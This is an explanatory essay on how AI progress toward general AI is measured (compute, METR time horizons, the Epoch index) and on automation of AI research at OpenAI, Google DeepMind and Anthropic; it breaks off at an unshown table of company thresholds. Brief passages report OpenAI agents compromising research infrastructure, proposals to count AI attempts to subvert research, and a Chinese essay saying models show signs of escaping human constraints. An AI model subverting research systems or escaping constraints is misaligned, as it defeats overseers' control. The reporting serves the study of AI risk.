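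Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets competitors catch up cheaply. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks this is because most progress comes from better training data, and a competitor can collect much of that data by asking the stronger model questions. If progress came mainly from secret training tricks, catching up should be harder. The lag varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. A count of the compute used to train a distilled model leaves out most of what the original's developer used, so it understates the copy's capabilities.

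Developers can also get more ability from a finished model by letting it write more steps or make more attempts. The legal thresholds count training compute, so this extra computation doesn't change a model's legal category. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI estimate that the price of answering a graduate-level science question at a fixed accuracy falls about 13-fold a year. An approach that requires a thousand attempts may therefore be too expensive for most users when a model comes out but affordable two years later.

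Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, and suggested that other companies do the same so that people could judge the pace of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Better data and algorithms lower perplexity just as extra compute does, so it should follow effective compute more closely than a FLOP count does. But companies would have to measure it on the same text, and it still wouldn't capture gains from reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

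### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known attempt to measure ability directly comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which uses the time a skilled person takes to do the same work as its unit, so that the results would mean something outside the test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article critical of the measure.

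METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to work through tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and software can check whether they succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length.

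Each AI then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that links its success rate to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

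METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A slope of 0.6, close to what METR's figures for that model imply, gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon, so the same model can seem to handle more than a day's work or barely an hour's, depending on which is used. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually takes several times less. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. Among tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results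 on the rest.

In the original data, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. It was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, according to Understanding AI. Progress then sped up. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3 times at the older rate.

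### How far to trust the horizons

METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if some of the test tasks are too hard for the model, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. METR (2026) expanded its suite that January to 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and people had completed only five of those while being timed. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that METR estimated most of the human completion times.

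METR (2026) also checked how much the result for Opus 4.6 would change under other reasonable statistical choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 12 hours to about seven, largely because the model had done extremely well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on those problems. The model had also failed a few of the easiest tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's record had improved. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

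The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they look, because an extreme value in noisy data is often an overestimate. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. But METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account makes tasks look harder and raises the horizons by 28–47%.

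The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts also depend more on the doubling time. The horizon must double 5.6 times to grow from a working week of 40 hours to a working year of 2,000, which takes about 20 months at the newer rate and 40 at the older one. If today's horizon were too high by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by about four months at the newer rate. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

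The doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for machines. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress looks less impressive as a result, but GPT-5 had already passed this easy range in August 2025, so the range can't explain why the horizon has grown so quickly since.

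### Joining many tests on one scale

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The index also lets researchers compare models even though few have been run on all the same tests. Raw scores are hard to compare across tests, because 60% on an easy test may be less impressive than 20% on a hard one. Researchers also can't compare an old model directly with a new one if the old model's tests have become too easy to be worth running.

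Epoch AI borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope α describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, we can compare A with C through B's scores.

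Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A later model with an ability of 154 should score 97% and 35%. Someone who followed only the easy test would think progress had almost stopped. The index keeps rising as long as researchers keep adding harder tests.

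Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

The index can reveal progress that a count of training compute would miss. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in 2026, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

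How much "1.9 times as fast" means depends on whether each point on the scale represents the same increase in ability. Lewis (2026) compares AI measures with temperature in *General capability*. An extra degree Celsius is the same increase in heat on a cold day as on a warm one, but nobody has shown that an extra point on any AI benchmark or index is always the same increase in ability. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally may matter more than all later improvements combined. On this view, researchers can use test scores to rank models but not to establish whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

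The time horizon is a partial answer to Lewis, since employers already care about hours of work. It also roughly agrees with the index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's latest figure. But both measures rely mainly on tasks with answers that software can check, so they could agree and still be poor guides to how well AI does other work.

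### Clean tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most jobs involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that a program can't score. The people it times are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

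Google and OpenAI have published enough information to estimate the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at work. Naam, an author and investor, used their figures on the tasks that their own staff give to AI. He calculated that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He extrapolated from benchmark trends that the models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about six hours and nine hours, respectively, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

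Part of this difference comes from how people measure the length of a task. Naam notes that an expert in a field may be as much as ten times faster than the general programmers METR timed. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which AI would close in two doublings, or about seven months at METR's latest rate. But Naam doesn't think AI's performance on real work just trails the benchmark by a short delay, because the gap was widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict.

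OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (2026), is more favourable. The estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This doesn't contradict Naam, who used a higher standard of reliability. OpenAI's agents were quickly getting better at long tasks that they still usually failed, while the length of task they could reliably finish grew slowly. An employer who has to check every result would care more about the second trend.

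Slow growth on real tasks may also reflect how staff choose what to give the AI. As it improves, they may give it harder problems of the same length, and the success rate would then rise more slowly than the AI's ability. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is less like real work.

The larger worry is about work that nobody can grade automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, because an automatic checker can grade a proof or a piece of code but not the choice of a research direction, which may take years to turn out good or bad.

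Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some open-ended tasks that METR added to its November update. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results did not surprise him.

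But the models were improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish because there are so few tasks and they can only be marked by people's opinions. If open-ended work follows checkable work after a delay, forecasters can still use the existing trends by adding the delay, but if the gap keeps growing, those trends will make general AI seem closer than it is. One year of ratings on a few tasks isn't enough to decide between these possibilities.

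### Which number would mean general AI?

In MIRI's 2013 analysis, Muehlhauser asked for a better measure, one that progressed predictably enough to extrapolate and on which a particular level of performance would robustly imply that general AI had arrived. He knew of no such measure at the time.

The new measures meet his first requirement reasonably well, at least over a few years, but none of them meets the second. There is no agreed amount of compute at which general AI appears, and the ten factors of ten in the example at the start of this section reflect that. The Epoch index has no human score to use as a target, because no person has taken all its tests. An expert who did would score very well in one subject and poorly in most of the others. A model could score higher than the average person on such an index and still be unable to learn a job.

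A long enough time horizon looks like a more natural threshold for general AI. An AI that could do a year's work in any profession at 80% reliability would come close to most people's idea of general AI. But METR has measured horizons mainly in software. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

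If the slowest kind of work were a thousandfold behind software and improved at the same rate, it would be ten doublings behind, or three years at METR's latest rate and almost six at the original one. After AI completes a year-long software project, there could therefore be several more years of warning, or hardly any if other fields are closer to software than METR expects.

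## Is AI doing AI research the best remaining warning?

People who extend trends in compute or time horizons usually assume the trends will continue at the same pace. AI research automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, could change that pace. A better model may help researchers build its successor sooner, and the successor may help even more with the model after that. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Many people now watch for it because it matters for both how much time is left before general AI and what AI can do today.

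Suppose general AI is ten years away at today's rate of progress, and automation raises that rate by half every year. The first year brings one year's worth of progress at today's rate, the second brings 1.5, the third 2.25 and the fourth about 3.4, so general AI arrives after about four years and four months. A forecaster who checked after two years would find 7.5 of the ten years' worth left. At the second year's rate, that would take five more years, but it would actually take less than two and a half because the rate keeps rising.

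Automation is also relevant to Etzioni's first canary, a machine that formulates its own learning problems without relying on people to choose the goal and prepare the data. AI agents now write much of the code, help prepare the data and monitor training, but people still mostly choose the goal.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* describes this researcher as a group of agents that could tackle complex problems independently, in fields from mathematics to economics. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, still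 expects people to set the goals.

The intern is far from reliable. In October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, twice the March rate, but their success varied widely by type of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's November report and an article about it on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

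| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI explained in September that it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have taken. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

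Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If staff gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks writing code to run finished models, the success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be about 66%, even though the agents had not improved.

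Researchers find the agents useful. Between May and October, the agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies they thought the agents let each person do about two-thirds more work.

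The models have improved much more slowly than agents' working time has grown. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the industry. Most of the growth in agents' work came after May, so the comparison could miss a more recent acceleration. But OpenAI's faster rate could also reflect its larger supply of computing power.

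### How AI can write most of the code and barely speed up progress

In this invented example, a team needs 100 working days to find one improvement to a model and confirm that it works. In the middle case below, AI writes 90% of the code almost instantly, but people spend six extra days checking it. In the last case, AI also chooses experiments so well that the team needs only half as many.

| Step | Days without AI | Days when AI writes 90% of the code | Days when AI also halves the experiments |
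|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 45 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Interpreting results | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Checking and combining the work | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **100** | **88** | **65.5** |
| **Speed compared with no AI** | **1** | **1.14** | **1.53** |

AI writes nine-tenths of the team's code, but the team works only 14% faster because coding took just a fifth of its time before. Instant code that needed no extra checking would make the team only 25% faster, while halving the experiments would help much more.

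The same arithmetic suggests that a large acceleration could come late. If AI did everything except choose what to try, and experiments took no time, only ten days would remain and the team would be ten times as fast. If AI then cut those ten days to one, the team would be 100 times as fast. But real experiments take time, and if running them always took at least 22.5 days, the team could become at most about 4.4 times as fast without more or better chips.

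AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that searches for better algorithms, is a smaller example of the effect. It sped up a piece of code used to multiply matrices during Gemini's training by 23%. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%. The code must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time.

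A real team doesn't have to finish each step before it starts the next. Researchers whose agents write the code can run several experiments at once, if they have enough chips. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though its computing capacity had also grown significantly. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

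### Google DeepMind's conflicting signals

Google DeepMind's own figures resemble the middle case in the table. In October 2026 it published a safety report on its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. It rated the risk of such an acceleration as low for now. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), also from iXBT, gives the evidence:

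- AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code.
- Agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed human work.
- Twelve senior managers and specialists answered a survey about the effect on research. People remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.
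- An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google credited to more investment and computing power.

Google's leaders sounded more excited. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that same week that the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini helping to create the next Gemini. By 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was calling self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

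These statements can all be true, because AI can contribute to every new model without making the whole process much faster, and many people would call that self-improvement. Brin also said that Google would be a couple of models ahead by the time people saw his remarks, so he may have had newer evidence than was used in the safety report. But neither executive gave a measurement as specific as the safety report's. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind pointed to Gemini versions arriving within weeks of each other as a sign that improvement could be getting faster. But a company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

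The near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement since October 2025 is stronger evidence of an acceleration. The three companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic and Google each measured their recent progress against their own past, while OpenAI's figure is compared with an industry trend. Together they suggest that any acceleration so far is modest or uneven. Many insiders expect that to change soon. Specialists at all three companies told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months.

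### Choosing the next experiment

In the example above, the team gained more from choosing better experiments than from faster coding. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. The AI they were testing, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second AI, which stayed the same throughout, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The Researcher then decided what to try next.

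The eight tasks included selecting training text and making models resistant to hostile prompts. Each attempt could use a single H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task. The experts were first paid to study the relevant research for four to 16 hours, then worked with the same chip, time limits and AI programmer. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

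The main measure is how much computation the AI needs to match an expert's result. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the AI is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An AI attempt cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

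Despite this apparent sharp acceleration in efficiency, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends are possible because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose the expert achieves 90% of the final improvement in the first 20 hours and the remaining 10% in the next 20. An AI whose results were always 11% better would match the expert's final score after 20 hours. It would count as twice as efficient, although its final result was only 11% better. A laboratory short of chips would still value that efficiency, but the final results are weaker evidence that AI is learning to make discoveries that people couldn't.

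To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they borrowed from published work. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a component, and none introduced a new one. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts contained no inventions either. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard, so the tasks may have given people and machines too little time or reason to do so.

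The tasks were also tidier than most research, because the Researcher could see a score after each experiment and knew what it was trying to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a weakness that would matter in a real laboratory. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that.

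TasteVal bears on how much warning is left if better research taste feeds back into AI research. Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2026 work Jaffe and Sherburn summarise, calculated that algorithmic progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index increased effective research effort by about 17%. They estimated the actual increase at about 9%, but left out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurements of taste, progress became self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, provided AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress became self-sustaining only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, since experiments on one chip may be a poor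 guide to work at a large laboratory.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gave the AI a problem to solve, so a perfect score would not count as Etzioni's first canary. Two other tests come closer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points in either direction. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

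In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. This is only indirect evidence, because political science is very different from training neural networks, but it points to the same gap as the research on AI safety proposals.

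Practice at OpenAI is similar. From January to August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. The researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. Some of those who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and safety still credited people with every important idea.

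This warning has not clearly gone off, though it looks closer to doing so than it did in September. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. It may be hard to tell when they lose it, because a good research direction can take years to prove its worth, and people can easily dispute who deserves credit for an idea that emerged in conversation.

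### Which measures would move first?

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 ways to track automation and its effects. They treat tests of research ability as leading indicators. How early the other measures would change likely depends on what has to happen first.

| Measure | When it would probably move | What could mislead people |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research ability | Before an acceleration | Tests are tidier than real research |
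| List of actions AI may take without human approval | Before | Staff may not follow the list |
| Share of real research tasks AI completes | Before and during | Staff change which tasks they delegate |
| Researchers' time saved | During | People misjudge it, or spend it checking AI's work |
| Share of code changes made without human work | During | A company can raise it by checking less |
| Compute's share of research spending | During | Bigger training runs raise it too |
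| Progress per unit of compute | During, but visible only afterwards | Other improvements can have the same effect |
| Number of human researchers | After, if at all | Companies may hire more people as each becomes more productive |

The share of tasks that AI completes is an early warning, but the example of the 100-day project shows why we can't use it to predict a date. AI could do most of the tasks while the few that remained took most of the time. The measure would be more useful if companies weighted each task by how much it delayed the rest of the work.

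Researchers' time is closer to what matters, provided someone measures it properly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to record how researchers divide their day. If researchers spent all the time they saved on coding checking the results, the company would have automated a lot of work without gaining much speed.

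Progress per unit of compute comes closest to measuring the acceleration itself. Chan and colleagues define it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Developers can calculate it only after training and testing new models, so the result arrives late. The estimates are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the current rate of improvement is so wide that a large change in pace could go unnoticed. Even a clear speedup would not be proof that AI had caused it, since the company might have hired more people or run more experiments.

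Measuring human oversight of code changes requires both the share of changes that agents make by themselves, which Google DeepMind already reports, and the number of faults that get through at each level of human review. If agents make more changes alone and faults stay rare, people are becoming less of a bottleneck, but if faults multiply, the company may only be checking less. Chan and colleagues would also count attempts by AI to subvert the research process. In July, OpenAI discovered a serious case in which agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

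Some companies have set capability thresholds for self-improvement, but, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out, Chan and colleagues give no clear level at which automation becomes excessive. The 100-day example suggests watching the slowest remaining steps, especially experiments and human checks, rather than waiting for AI to write a certain percentage of the code. For instance, a company that lets agents launch large training runs without approval has removed a delay that faster coding could not shorten.

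Waiting for the models themselves to improve faster would give more convincing evidence, but much less warning. Google DeepMind had months of results from 92 tests and still couldn't tell whether an apparent 30% speedup in progress was real. If it was, it had been under way since the spring.

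## Who sees the new warnings, and do they lead to action?

Staff at a few companies see the best evidence of AI research automation first, and even they disagree about what it means. A warning that everyone can see may also fail to prompt action if each person waits for someone else to react. This was the social part of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that general AI has no fire alarm.

He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968 as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

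| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Being in a group also made students slower to notice the smoke. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students alone noticed it in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20 seconds.

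Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed put because they didn't want to look panicky. Each tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, and saw only calm faces. But those who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. So other people's calm may have changed what the students believed as well as what they were willing to do.

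A fire alarm helps in either case. Alarms often ring when there is no fire, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. But it creates common knowledge, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Latané and Darley's smoke experiment was small, and according to the podcast Skeptoid, there were widespread reports in 2019 that researchers had debunked the bystander effect. Those reports were about a study of security-camera footage, in which someone stepped in during about nine out of ten public fights and arguments. A fight is much harder to mistake for something harmless than thin smoke is, so Latané and Darley's result is most relevant when the evidence is ambiguous, as Yudkowsky expected the evidence about general AI to be.

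### Did an alarm go off in 2026?

Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a moment before general AI arrived when everyone knew they could call it imminent, and act on that, without embarrassment. He allowed that the signs might become blatant near the end. Some people would then feel able to say general AI was ten years away, but he expected others to keep disputing it.

By late 2026, people could voice extreme worry about AI without much fear of standing out. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to the risk surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Anthropic's chief executive,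 Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The public was worried too. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Our World in Data reported in November that 73% of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Published polls create a weak form of common knowledge, because worried people can learn from them that most others are worried too.

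Chinese officials also discussed the danger openly. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

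The American government's talk of "super intelligence" is weaker evidence than it sounds that officials think superhuman AI is near, because the term is mostly a new name for existing AI. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the term is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

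None of this means that people agree general AI is close. The pollsters asked about speed, safety and survival, and someone can think AI is moving too fast while believing that general AI is decades away. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Prominent researchers such as LeCun and Sutton still thought that language models lacked something essential. Yudkowsky was right that nobody could point to one event that had settled the question.

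Public opinion may also have reacted most to an earlier event, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which was a product people could try for themselves rather than a scientific result or a score. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, despite the progress in between. The June survey predates the summer's incidents and September's resignations, and the question covers much more than the danger from general AI.

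### Why an alarm might not be enough

The students in the smoke-filled room would have lost nothing by leaving, and leaving would have protected them whatever the others did. But an AI company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may not make anyone safer. Common knowledge of the danger would remove the embarrassment of slowing down, but the company would still have a reason to keep going.

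The public feels the same conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted companies to slow down. But most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. Trump cited competition with China as his reason for resisting a slowdown.

Companies are making a similar argument. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the second list alone.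 Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused and careless ones didn't, the careless ones would set the pace. It remains free to pause, and has made some commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

The argument is sound but limited, and each leading company could make it about the others. It also weakens the main advantage company policies had over a fire alarm, which was that the company had decided how to respond before the pressure began.

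### Thresholds in place of signposts

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. A signpost is only a sign that general AI may be getting closer, and people still have to decide how to respond. Someone who sets a threshold tries to debate the response early, before anyone has to carry it out.

The three leading companies have each set at least one threshold for AI that does AI research. The table is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

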